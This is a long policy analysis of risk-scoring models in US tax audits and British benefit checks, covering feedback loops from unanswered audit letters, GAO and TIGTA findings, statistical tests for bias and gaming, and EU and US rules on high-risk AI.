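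IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely than others to reply to audit letters. Officials nevertheless estimated that unanswered letters inflate the measured error rate by a similar amount for both groups. Suppose 40 percent of audited Black taxpayers and 30 percent of other audited taxpayers don't reply, and 15 percent of those who don't reply in each group were eligible. The measured error rate would then be 6 points too high for Black taxpayers and 4.5 points too high for others. For it to be 4.5 points too high in both groups, only about 11 percent of the Black taxpayers who didn't reply could have been eligible. That is possible, but GAO gives no figures to check this.

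### How default audits shape the next plan

The IRS plans its audits by type of case, such as returns that claim a particular combination of credits. Its planning tool uses past no-change, default and response rates for each type and assumes that future audits will turn out the same way. Take two types of case in which a quarter of the claims are correct, and suppose everyone with a correct claim who replies can prove it. The only difference is that people in type B move more often and miss more letters:

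| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct claims | 250 | 250 |
| Share who don't reply | 10% | 40% |
| Audits that end with no change | 225 | 150 |
| Recorded no-change rate | 22.5% | 15% |
| Credits withheld, at $4,000 each | $3.1 million | $3.4 million |

Type B looks like the better target, although its claims are just as accurate as type A's. A planner who moves audits from A to B will get more non-responses and a lower no-change rate, so the move will seem right. The agency has a result for every audit, but some results are wrong, more often for people who are hard to reach. This differs from the problem of selective labels, where the agency has no result for the claims it didn't check.

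GAO also recommended that the IRS judge its selection system by other measures, such as revenue protected. That wouldn't break the loop, as the last row of the table shows, because withheld credits count as protected revenue whether or not the taxpayer was entitled to them. Type B therefore scores higher on that measure too, and it is the one IRS planners have favored in recent years. Aiming for a high response rate would favor type A.

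GAO says only that the IRS "could be" selecting people in this way, and the evidence on planning is mixed. Officials said that plans built around different goals tend to be similar. GAO took this as a sign that the IRS could give weight to demographic equity without losing revenue. The similarity could equally mean that the planning tool has little influence over who gets audited, which would make the feedback loop weak at this stage.

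The evidence is stronger for the scoring model. In its pilot, the model the IRS adopted in 2024 had a lower no-change rate than the old one, but it also selected a high share of audits that ended in default because the taxpayer didn't reply. A model trained on past audits to predict a "change" will do well if it learns to predict who won't reply, even if nobody intends that. Officials told GAO that they planned to explore the problem by building pilot models with and without the unanswered audits.

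In 2025 TIGTA recommended that the IRS use audit results to monitor and refine the selection models of two other divisions, which cover small businesses, the self-employed and large companies. That is sound advice where examiners usually deal with the taxpayer and establish the facts. If the IRS applied it to mail audits without first separating out the audits closed by default, it would strengthen the feedback loop.

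### Scores from 2001 and records that can't settle a case

Some of the risk scores in the Dependent Database differ by sex, and the IRS hadn't updated them since the system began in 2001. GAO doesn't say which sex gets the higher scores or by how much. The scores could have been accurate in 2001 if men and women made different errors then, but custody and family patterns can change a great deal in two decades. The IRS's manual forbids discrimination by sex. The gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants is widest among unmarried men with children, so higher scores for men would deserve particular attention.

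To document the rules, the IRS gave GAO an equally old assessment, from 2001, which covered how the rules applied and what no-change rates they produced but not why the IRS had chosen those rules. Officials answered that most of the rules test the legal conditions for the credit, such as relationship and residence, and that the IRS regularly evaluates how the rules perform. It relies mainly on the no-change rate to do this, so any distortion of that rate by default audits also distorts the evaluation.

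GAO also found that the older scoring model, which ranked returns for about 15 years, could under certain conditions give a return a lower score than another even if it broke all the same rules and more. Averaging the rules' confidence values would have this effect. If one return breaks a rule with a confidence value of 0.9, its average is 0.9. If a second return breaks that rule and another with a value of 0.5, its average is 0.7, so it ranks lower.

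In 2011 the IRS assessed the Federal Case Registry, an outside record of child-support orders and custody, and found it too unreliable to justify changing a return automatically. The law allows automatic changes only for clear mistakes such as bad arithmetic. The study also found that the registry's data varied in quality from place to place. The IRS still uses the registry to pick returns for audits that freeze refunds, and officials say it remains a strong sign of risk.

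That position is reasonable if an audit is only a request for information. A doubtful record can justify asking an aunt whether her nephew lives with her. But the IRS freezes the refundable part of her claim during the audit and refuses the credit if she doesn't reply. In that case the registry has in effect determined the outcome, although the IRS judged it too weak a basis for doing so. The aunt also can't correct the record through the IRS, which tells taxpayers to contact the state child-support agency that supplied the information.

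The IRS is trying to improve its other main source, the Kidlink file of parents and children. Officials told GAO they were working with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' missing Social Security numbers. This could help unmarried fathers in particular, since birth records often lack their numbers, but it wouldn't help aunts or grandparents.

### From the 2023 promises to six open recommendations

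In September 2023, four months after the head of the IRS acknowledged that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates, the agency announced that it would shift attention to high earners, partnerships and large corporations. It promised not to raise audit rates for people earning less than $400,000 and to add "new fairness safeguards" for those who claim the EITC. GAO reports that the IRS also planned to cut the number of mail audits focused on certain refundable credits, including the EITC. EITC returns made up 78 percent of the audits that the office responsible had planned for fiscal year 2023.

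The number of audits has since fallen sharply. Treasury counted nearly 69,000 completed audits of returns with refundable credits in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2026, a rate of about 92,000 a year. In the mid-2010s the IRS audited roughly 400,000 EITC returns a year. The 2023 promise probably explains little of this drop, because audits were already falling before then and the IRS lost a large part of its staff in 2025.

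Cutting the number of audits also doesn't make selection fairer. If the IRS cut the 2014 audit rates for EITC claimants by three-quarters for every group, the rate would fall from 2.99 to 0.75 percent for Black claimants and from 1.04 to 0.26 percent for others. The gap would shrink from about 2 points to half a point, and far fewer honest people would be audited. But Black claimants would still be almost three times as likely as others to be audited. The ratio could rise if the IRS kept only the audits of the highest-scoring claimants and Black claimants made up a larger share of that group, much as single parents make up more of the top 1 percent of French scores than of the top 5 percent.

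The IRS accepted all six of the recommendations that GAO made in April 2024 and said it had set up a team of experts from across the agency to deal with unintended disparities. GAO's tracking page gives the IRS's replies from January 2025:

| What GAO recommended | The IRS's reply | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate no-change rates with and without default audits | Would present three rates at the yearly review of the Dependent Database | June 2025 |
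| Write guidance on using equity research when planning audits | Would include it in the plan for fiscal year 2026 | January 2026 |
| Make sure reviews of selection algorithms cover inputs and assumptions | Had set up a process in January 2023 | Three to four years after the start |
| Write guidance on testing for demographic bias | Was drafting it and would analyze which cases it selects | September 2025 |
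| Use measures besides the no-change rate | Had already reviewed revenue protected | None given |
| Assess the Federal Case Registry and Kidlink | Planned a review | July 2025 |

In July 2026, GAO still listed all six recommendations as open, and its page showed no reply from the IRS later than January 2025. The IRS had said it had already acted on two of them, and GAO planned to ask for documents to confirm this. Four of the expected dates had passed, and nothing on the page indicated that the IRS had met them.

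Part of the delay may reflect a disagreement about what fairness means. In response to an earlier GAO recommendation, the IRS had defined it as pursuing people who don't comply, selecting returns by the likelihood of error and respecting taxpayers' rights. By that definition, a system that audits one group three times as often is fair if that group's returns are three times as likely to contain errors. GAO wanted the IRS to consider demographic groups as well. The racial gap is a problem under either view, since the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others even when both had underpaid by similar amounts.

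### The change of administration

The IRS began its research on disparities under President Biden, who had announced a government-wide approach to equity in a 2021 executive order. GAO took its definition of equity from a second order, issued in 2023. President Trump revoked both orders when he took office in January 2025, along with a 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. In another order that month, he told the White House budget office to rewrite its rules on how agencies use AI.

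The IRS then had to change its own rules. It published interim AI policies in May 2024, issued a new interim policy in March 2025 and updated that in February 2026, according to GAO's March 2026 report. The IRS wrote that the purpose of its March 2025 memo was to keep the agency in line with the executive orders "that remain in effect" while it waited for new guidance. The memo did not end AI oversight, and the budget office's April 2025 rules still require agencies to assess the impact of high-impact AI, a category for systems whose output weighs heavily in decisions about people's rights or benefits. Those assessments are supposed to consider civil rights.

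The IRS told GAO that it would finish an analysis of demographic inequity in audit selection by September 2025. There is no public sign that it finished the analysis, and no announcement that it stopped. The research unit that did this work lost 63 people who worked on AI, so the project could have ended for lack of staff, without any decision to end it. Revoking the orders removed one reason for the IRS to continue, but the ban on discrimination by race and sex in its manual did not depend on them.

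Funding may matter as much as policy. The 2023 plan to audit more high earners relied on about $79.4 billion that Congress gave the IRS in 2022, and later laws cut the amount it can spend to about $25.9 billion. An agency with less to spend has a stronger reason to prefer cheap audits by mail. Money (2026) reported in May that the IRS had lost nearly a third of its audit staff and planned to rely on more AI and fewer human auditors. By November, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reported TIGTA's view that the agency's headcount was "consistent with historical staffing" levels, but that it had made cuts quickly and lost many experienced employees.

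### Incomplete lists and missing tests

Inspectors need to know which selection models an agency has before they can examine them. In its March 2026 report, GAO found that the IRS's internal list of 126 AI uses was incomplete. Officials mentioned several AI tools that contractors provided to help build criminal cases, none of which were on the list. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system to spot employees who might misuse its data, but didn't list it until June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries left out how the use was supposed to benefit the agency.

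Changing definitions also affect which models appear on the list. In 2023, federal guidance told agencies to include every regression model, however simple, but the 2024 guidance dropped that requirement. France's benefit-scoring formula is a logistic regression, so an American agency using a similar formula in the same way both years might have had to list it only in 2023.

GAO made eight recommendations, including a plan to fill gaps in AI skills and better checks on the list, and the IRS agreed to all of them. The recommendations deal more with management than with fairness. According to FedScoop, officials warned that without good models the IRS would be less able to reduce the number of audits that end without a change in tax. Officials were still describing the value of AI partly in terms of this no-change rate two years after GAO had explained why a low rate can mislead.

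In *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy*, published in November 2024, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) warned that AI could amplify existing biases if the data used to build it reflect them. Audits closed by default because the taxpayer didn't reply are an example, since differences in who replies to letters show up in the data as differences in who made an error.

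TIGTA returned to the subject in September 2026 with a report on how the IRS checks the data behind its high-impact AI. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, quotes its main result, that one of the five uses TIGTA examined had documents describing how the IRS had tested it. Managers said they had checked whether the data were suitable. They admitted that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but hadn't made written procedures a priority.

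The tests may have been run even though the documents are missing, and five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency. Bracken's account doesn't identify the five, so the result can't be applied to the Dependent Database in particular. But an undocumented test is of little use to anyone who later has to repeat it, and the people who ran it may have left in the 2025 cuts.

TIGTA also found that the IRS had not fully followed the federal rules on AI risk. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the IRS now uses AI for hundreds of purposes and in some cases hasn't yet assessed the risks. The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems already in use "as of November 2026", so some of these systems had been affecting taxpayers before their assessments were finished. TIGTA said it was concerned about "inaccurate, biased,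 or unreliable" results, which shows that bias was still part of an official inspection more than a year after the change of administration.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found a problem when it tested the fairness of a machine-learning model used on requests for Universal Credit advances. New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they repay out of later payments. Fraudsters had exploited advances by applying in other people's names, so the department began using the model to pick out risky requests, which staff review before paying.

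The National Audit Office, which audits British government departments, noted in its July 2023 report on the DWP's accounts that the department had only a limited ability to test the model for unfair effects on people with protected characteristics. These are traits covered by British equality law, such as age, sex, race and disability. Testing was limited partly because claimants don't have to answer questions about these traits, and many don't. A department can't compare how often a model wrongly flags disabled and other claimants if it doesn't know who is disabled. The people who skip the questions may also differ from those who answer.

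The DWP carried out a fuller fairness analysis in February 2024. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom of information request, and the Guardian reported on it that December. The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity". The model wrongly picked out people from some groups more often than others, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis didn't cover race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. Statistically significant differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they aren't necessarily large, because even small differences can be significant in a system with many thousands of requests.

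The department concluded that the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination, because a member of staff always makes the final decision on a payment. A careful reviewer can stop a wrong flag from becoming a refusal, but the review takes time, and someone who asks for an advance may have nothing else to live on until the first payment arrives. In the Dutch childcare scandal, caseworkers also made every decision to stop a benefit, so human review protects claimants only if staff have the time, information and authority to reject the model's flags.

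### Two British statements a month apart

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share of the referrals proved justified, and how both figures varied by protected characteristic. The minister gave none of these figures, replying in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the department doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

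On November 19, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. The department said staff would make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

The two statements are compatible because a review is not officially a fraud investigation. In a Targeted Case Review, staff check whether a claim at risk of being incorrect is accurate, and any error may be an honest mistake. If they suspect fraud, they can pass the case on, but the referral then comes from a person, so the October answer depends on the word "directly". The advances model fits the same description because it sends requests to staff for review, not to fraud investigators.

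But a model can affect who is investigated without referring anyone. Suppose single parents make 100,000 claims and other people make 900,000. The model selects 4 percent of the first group's claims and 2 percent of the second's for review, and staff refer 5 percent of the reviewed claims in each group to fraud investigators. Staff therefore refer 200 claims from single parents and 900 from other people. A single parent is twice as likely to face an investigation, but official figures would show no referrals by AI in either group.

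The difference could be justified if single parents' claims contain twice as many errors. To check, an outsider would need to know how many people in each group the model selected for review and what the reviews found. Spencer asked about investigations, so even a complete answer might not have included those figures.

The model is being tested while the department expands its reviews. In the answer, the minister cited up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff and a commitment to save a gross £14.6 billion through work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. The minister also put benefit fraud at 2.2 percent, down from a peak of 3.0 percent in 2021–22. A savings target can create the same incentive that the second Dutch committee criticized, when budgets relied on money reclaimed from claimants. Gross savings exclude the cost of the reviews and any burden on people whose claims turn out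 to be correct.

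## How an agency could test for gaming, feedback and unequal burden

An agency's own files show how many single parents its model selected last year and how many of them lost money, but not how many wrong claims the model missed or how many people were entitled to the money but never replied. To estimate those numbers, the agency has to check some claims the model didn't select and follow up with some of the people who didn't reply. It can then run one test each for gaming, feedback and unequal burden.

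| Problem | Data needed | Calculation | Result that should trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Random checks, with the risk score each claim had | Error rate found minus error rate predicted, for each group | A gap larger than the margin of error in two samples |
| Gaming | Random checks, plus scores from an unchanged copy of the model | Change in predicted error compared with change in error found | Predicted error falls and the error found doesn't |
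| Unequal burden | Reply, outcome, delay and appeal for every check | Share of each group's correct claims that the agency checks, and the harm per check | One group's share is over 1.5 times another's, or harm outweighs gain |

These limits are suggestions, since no law sets them. An agency should choose its own before it sees any results, as Amsterdam did with the targets for its pilot. It should also expect false alarms. If it compares ten groups a year at the usual 5 percent significance level, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will seem to have a problem when none does. Repeating the test on a fresh sample before acting cuts the chance of a false alarm for any one group from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400.

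### How many random checks

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, an agency needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

random checks. For a rate of 25 percent and a margin of 3 points, that is 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0009, or about 800. The 1.96 sets the confidence level: about 95 of every 100 such samples would come within 3 points of the truth.

All 800 checks have to come from the group being measured. If the agency drew 800 checks from all claimants, a group that makes up 5 percent of them would supply only about 40, and the margin of error for that group would be 13 points. The agency therefore has to sample small groups more heavily and weight the results when it wants a figure for the whole population.

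Comparing two groups takes more checks, because both rates are uncertain. The number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which for rates of 25 and 20 percent gives about 1,100. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning that if the gap really is 5 points, four out of five samples of this size will detect it. A gap of 2.5 points would take about 4,500 checks in each group.

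The IRS can't make such comparisons from one year of research audits, which now cover fewer than 500 EITC claimants. If a fifth of those are Black, the estimated error rate for Black claimants has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, and the IRS would have to pool eight years of audits to reduce it to 3. By then the tax law and the model would probably have changed.

People who don't reply can make an estimate less reliable than a small sample would. If 200 of 800 people never answer and 150 of the other 600 made errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 19 to 44 percent. The agency can narrow this range by choosing 50 of the people who didn't reply at random and trying hard to reach them, by phone or through a local office. If 15 of the 50 made errors, the estimate for the whole group is about 26 percent, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. Some of the 50 may be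 claimants invented by fraudsters, so the agency should record separately the cases where it can't confirm that the claimant is real.

### Random checks beside the model's own

To compare the model's predictions with what examiners found, the agency has to store the score that each randomly chosen claim had when it came in. In the earlier example of an agency that had only ever checked separated parents, the model might predict errors in 24 percent of parents' claims and 10 percent of grandparents'. If 800 random checks in each group find errors in 25 percent of claims, the model is about right for parents but far too low for grandparents. The agency can correct this by adding the random results to the training data, with weights, and by not using the model to rank grandparents' claims until it has enough of them to learn from.

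The agency can also compare the error rates in random and model-selected checks to see whether the model is worth having. Rotterdam's model would have found about 32 violations per 100 people, compared with 21 for random selection. About 250 checks of each kind are enough to detect a difference of that size, so even a small city can find out within a year whether its model does better than random selection.

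The agency should also follow each group's share of checks from year to year. If one group's share climbs from 60 to 80 percent while random checks keep finding the same error rate in both groups, records from past checks are probably leading to more checks on that group, as in the urn model. A rising share isn't a fault if random checks show that the group's error rate is rising too.

These comparisons work only if examiners treat random and ordinary cases alike. At the IRS, research audits are far more thorough than EITC audits by mail, so part of any difference in results would come from the audit method. Examiners may also look less hard at a claim they know was chosen at random. The best design mixes unlabeled random cases into the ordinary queue, then gives a random subset of both kinds a thorough second examination.

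### Signs of gaming

Bunching, an excess of claims just below a limit, is the easiest sign of gaming to look for because the agency doesn't have to check any claims. Suppose a benefit has an income limit of $20,600, and the counts in neighboring bands suggest about 2,000 claims in the last $100 below it. Chance would rarely move that count by more than about 130, so it would not explain 2,900 claims. A cluster at $20,000 would be much weaker evidence, because honest people estimate in round numbers. If the limit changes and the cluster moves with it, people are responding to the limit rather than rounding, although some may really have turned down extra hours to stay eligible.

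An agency can also test for gaming when it changes a rule. Suppose it starts flagging claims that list no rent, and the share of claimants who list rent rises from 60 to 72 percent. Among people the rule doesn't affect, the share rises from 61 to 63 percent. The rule therefore seems to have led about 10 percent of the affected claimants to list rent. They may have invented it, or they may have been paying it all along without listing it. The agency can find out which by comparing how often random checks found listed rent to be false before and after the change.

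Clusters of linked claims are most useful for detecting organized fraud. An agency can count how many claims share a preparer, a device, a bank account or an unusual set of identical answers, and compare each preparer with others who have similar clients. But if a test wrongly flags one in 1,000 honest preparers, it will flag about ten of them in a population of 10,000. Many honest claims also come from the same few computers at libraries, shelters and free tax clinics. A cluster is therefore a good reason to examine the preparer's work, but not to freeze every client's money.

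A fall in scores that random checks don't confirm is more informative than any of these signs. To test for it, the agency keeps an unchanged copy of its model and runs each year's claims through it. Suppose the copy predicted errors in 25 percent of claims in the first year and 20 percent two years later, while 1,100 random checks in each of those years found errors in 25 percent. The margin of error on each random estimate is about 2.6 points, so claims now look safer but are no more accurate. If the random checks had also fallen to 20 percent, people would have been making fewer errors, perhaps because of a better form, and the agency would have no reason to worry.

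A gap can also appear without gaming, because a new law or a new kind of claimant can make an old model wrong. Engineers call this drift. To tell the two apart, the agency has to check which inputs changed, and whether the claims that changed are the ones examiners found to be false. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, TIGTA told the IRS to set up measures to reveal and correct drift in its audit-selection models. The IRS agreed but was waiting for new Treasury guidance. If those measures use only the results of operational audits, they will miss any gaming that succeeds, because a claim disguised well enough never reaches an examiner.

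### What happened to the people checked

To measure burden, the agency should record how each check ended in more detail than "change" or "no change". Here are two groups with 1,000 checks each:

| How the check ended | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner confirmed the claim | 150 | 150 |
| Examiner confirmed an error | 650 | 450 |
| Reply was insufficient | 100 | 150 |
| No reply | 100 | 250 |

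An agency that counts only confirmed claims as correct would report 15 percent for both groups. But 200 cases in group A and 400 in group B are unresolved. If a follow-up of a random sample of these cases finds that 15 percent of A's and 30 percent of B's were correct, the estimated totals of correct claims rise from 150 in each group to 180 in A and 270 in B. Such differences are likely, because GAO lists moving often and not having a bank account among the things that make it hard for low-income taxpayers to deal with the IRS.

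The share of correct claims that the agency checks can't come from the random sample alone, since a model that selects 1 percent of claims would have picked only about eight of 800. The agency can work it out from three figures that it can measure well:

share of correct claims checked = share of all claims checked × share of checked claims that are correct ÷ share of all claims that are correct

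Suppose an agency checks 3 percent of one group's claims and 1 percent of another's, and 20 percent of the checked claims in each group turn out to be correct. If 75 percent of all claims in the first group and 80 percent in the second are correct, the agency checks 0.8 percent of the first group's correct claims and 0.25 percent of the second's. Someone with a correct claim is then about three times as likely to be checked in the first group, even though checks find errors at the same rate in both. With a ratio that high, the agency should look for another target or set of inputs that finds a similar amount of money with a smaller gap. If it finds none, somebody has to decide openly whether the money justifies the unequal burden.

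Appeal results don't show what share of an agency's decisions were wrong. If 1,000 people lose a benefit, 20 appeal and 15 win, 75 percent of the appeals succeed but only 1.5 percent of the decisions change. When the success rate is high, the agency should reopen a random sample of the cases nobody appealed. Michigan's agency had reason to do this when only 8 percent of its fraud findings were upheld on appeal.

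The same record should show how many days the agency froze each payment and how much money it held back. An average can hide the worst cases, so the agency should also report how many people with correct claims waited more than 60 days. With these figures and a short survey about debt and missed rent, it can estimate the harm instead of guessing. With a gain of $3,000 for each wrong claim caught and a cost of $23 per check, raising the estimated harm to an honest claimant from $1,000 to $2,000 raises the chance of error needed to justify a check from 26 to 40 percent. The agency should then stop checking claims between those two thresholds, or find a gentler way to check them.

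### When nobody records race

An agency can usually run these tests by age or sex, which it already knows. For race, it can ask people, match its files to records that include race, or estimate race from names and addresses. Asking is the most accurate method where people answer, but many benefit claimants in Britain skip such questions. Such estimates can set lower and upper limits on a racial gap, as they did for US audits.

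Estimating race also requires a larger sample. In the earlier population, where half of taxpayers had an 80 percent probability of being Black and half had 20 percent, those probabilities capture only 36 percent of the variation in race. A regression on them therefore needs about 2.8 times as many checks to reach the same precision, so a comparison that would take 2,200 checks if race were known would take about 6,100. It would be cheaper to ask everyone in the random sample a voluntary question about race and use estimates only for those who decline.

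The objection to these tests is that an enforcement agency would build a file on the race of poor people. A later government could use the file for something else, or staff could look up individuals' race, as some Dutch investigators did with nationality. If race is estimated, people may also be insulted by a wrong label. These are good reasons to keep the data away from anyone who selects or examines claims. A small separate team can hold it, publish only totals for large groups, and delete the rest. Collecting no data would prevent its misuse, but a model can still be biased when the agency has no data on race, as the racial gap in IRS audits shows.

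The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, similarly lets organizations that build or use AI process data on race, health and other sensitive traits when that is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough. They must also limit who can see the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The ban on sharing could make it harder to have a university run the test, and because of the deletion rule, an agency that tests every year may have to collect the data again each time.

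### Reviewers who defer to the score

Staff who are allowed to reject a model's flags may still defer to its score. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that examiners tend to rely too much on risk scores and to look for familiar patterns of fraud. Ugale recommends that pilots test both the model's accuracy and how people use the tool. Ugale directs the Program Integrity Alliance, a US nonprofit that works on waste and fraud in public spending.

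The rate at which reviewers overrule a model is weak evidence of whether they check its work. Agreement in 98 percent of cases could mean that they accept its results without checking or that the model is very good. To distinguish between these explanations, the agency can run a trial on cases the model has flagged. It hides the score from reviewers in a randomly chosen half, and senior examiners later determine the correct outcome of every case. If reviewers open an investigation in 30 percent of cases with the score and 20 percent without it, about 290 cases in each half are enough to detect the difference. Each reviewer should get cases with and without the score, because otherwise one unusually strict reviewer could account for the difference.

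Suppose the trial finds that seeing the score leads reviewers to investigate 85 percent of wrong claims instead of 70, and 40 percent of correct claims instead of 25. Whether this deference to the score does more good than harm depends on what share of the flagged claims are wrong. If half of 1,000 flagged claims are wrong, reviewers catch 75 more wrong claims, worth $225,000 at $3,000 each, but also investigate 75 more honest people, which costs those people $75,000 if each loses $1,000. If only a fifth of the claims are wrong, the gain is $90,000 and the harm is $120,000.

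An agency can also add randomly chosen claims to the review queue, for example one case in 20, and make them look like any other flagged claim. It can then compare the reviewers' decisions on these claims with those of colleagues who know they are looking at a random sample, to see how often staff find fault with a claim simply because it is in the queue. The agency should pay these claims as usual during the review so that nobody has to wait for money because of the trial. Experiments with deliberately false scores should use only closed cases.

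### The price of random checks and who pays it

Random checks take examiners away from more promising claims. If a model-selected mail audit finds an average of $2,580 (86 percent of $3,000) and a random one finds $675, replacing 2,200 model-selected audits with random ones gives up about $4.2 million. A research audit is more thorough and takes as long as about twelve mail audits, so 2,200 of them would displace 26,400 mail audits and give up about $67 million. Although that is about 0.3 percent of the $22.7 billion in improper EITC payments, it is a lot of money to give up for measurement.

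Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. The agency gives all 2,200 people a light check and a random 200 of them a thorough one as well, which would bring the cost down to about $10 million. The light check misses some errors, so the agency uses the thorough checks to estimate the share missed and correct the overall error rate. For example, if the light check catches 70 percent of errors, a true error rate of 25 percent looks like 17.5 percent. Because the 200 include only about 45 wrong claims, the correction adds about 5 percentage points of uncertainty to the overall rate. Year-to-year comparisons are less affected, as long as the light check misses about the same share of errors each year.

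Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and the US states that run food assistance can do this for much less, because they already check random claims. If they stored each sampled claim's risk score with the result, they could run the feedback test at almost no extra cost, although their samples may be too small to compare minority groups.

The harder objection is that random checks burden people whom nobody suspects of anything. In a sample of 2,200 with error rates of 25 and 20 percent, about 1,700 people would have done nothing wrong. If a check cost each of them $1,000, they would lose $1.7 million in total while the benefits went mostly to other people, which would be hard to justify to a claimant.

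Much of that harm is avoidable. A random check isn't based on suspicion, so the agency has no reason to freeze the payment. It can pay on time, ask for only one or two documents, and phone people who don't reply instead of refusing their claims. If this cuts the harm to $200, the total falls to about $340,000. The agency could also compensate people. The Taxpayer Advocate Service proposes to pay those whose research audits end with no change, but that would leave out honest people who couldn't prove their claims. Paying $200 to everyone who completes the check would include them and cost at most $440,000. About $99,000 of that would go to people who had overclaimed, which some voters would resent, but the payment would also improve the estimate by getting more people to reply.

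The agency also has to weigh the sample against the needless checks it could prevent. If an agency makes 100,000 model-selected checks a year and 14 percent fall on people with correct claims, those checks already burden 14,000 honest people. A better model that spared one in eight of them would make up for the 1,700 burdened by the sample, even if random checks were as harsh as the others. The sample may not lead to such an improvement, and it can't if the agency collects the results but never acts on them.

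### What European law will require

The AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that checks sickness benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some for a caseworker. They class it as high-risk even though the caseworker decides, because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

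Agencies will have trouble avoiding the category by relabeling a model. The draft leaves out software that only suggests which office or official should handle an application, but it includes a system whose assessment helps decide whether an outside body should examine a health care application in depth. The Act's exemption for minor procedural tools also doesn't cover any listed system that profiles people, as most risk scores do.

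These duties mostly don't apply to tax. The European Commission reads "benefits" as excluding tax remission, even when it gives people financial support. It also treats tax authorities' compliance checks as administrative work, not law enforcement, unless they are punitive. A model that picks returns for ordinary audits would therefore usually not be covered, while one that profiles people to detect tax crimes might be. Coverage depends on the kind of payment, so Dutch childcare benefit would count although the tax administration ran it. A refundable credit like the EITC would be a hard case, since part of it cancels tax and the rest is paid in cash. The Act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, which would probably exclude a scheme like Robodebt.

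None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027, and gave public authorities until August 2, 2030 to make existing systems comply. France's family benefits fund could keep using its present model for more than three years before it has to comply, unless it significantly changes the design after the 2027 date. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

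When the duties apply, whoever builds a high-risk system must look for biases in its data that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. An agency that buys a model from a contractor has a weaker obligation. The 2026 amendment lets it use sensitive data to test for bias but "does not create any obligation" to do so. This leaves a gap because much of the burden depends on how the agency uses the model, and the contractor can't know, for example, that the agency sends letters to old addresses. Equality bodies will be able to get documents about a system through the national regulator, which may spare future investigators the two years of requests that preceded the Rotterdam findings.

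### What US federal policy requires now

US federal agencies already have to follow rules on high-impact AI, though these come from White House policy instead of a statute. The rules are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the OMB, the White House budget office. The memo covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its effects before and during use, train the people who oversee it, and offer a remedy or appeal to those it affects. The agency must stop using a system that falls short of these practices.

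The IRS's policy, as Money quotes it, includes AI that "informs or influences whether a taxpayer will be subject to audit". That wording would cover the Dependent Database's scoring model. Without such wording, an agency could argue that a risk score is never the principal basis for a decision, since an examiner decides the case.

Agencies had to document compliance within a year of the memo and must publicly disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Each Treasury bureau first judges which of its own systems are high-impact, and a department-wide board can overrule it, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Compliance Plan*. In September 2026, five months after the deadline, TIGTA found that the IRS still hadn't assessed the risks of some of its AI.

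The listed practices let agencies decide what counts as a test. An agency could assess a selection model using only the results of its own past selections, count unanswered letters as errors, and report that the model performs well. The memo also binds only federal agencies. States run unemployment insurance and most food assistance, so a new system like Michigan's would fall under whatever rules the state had made.
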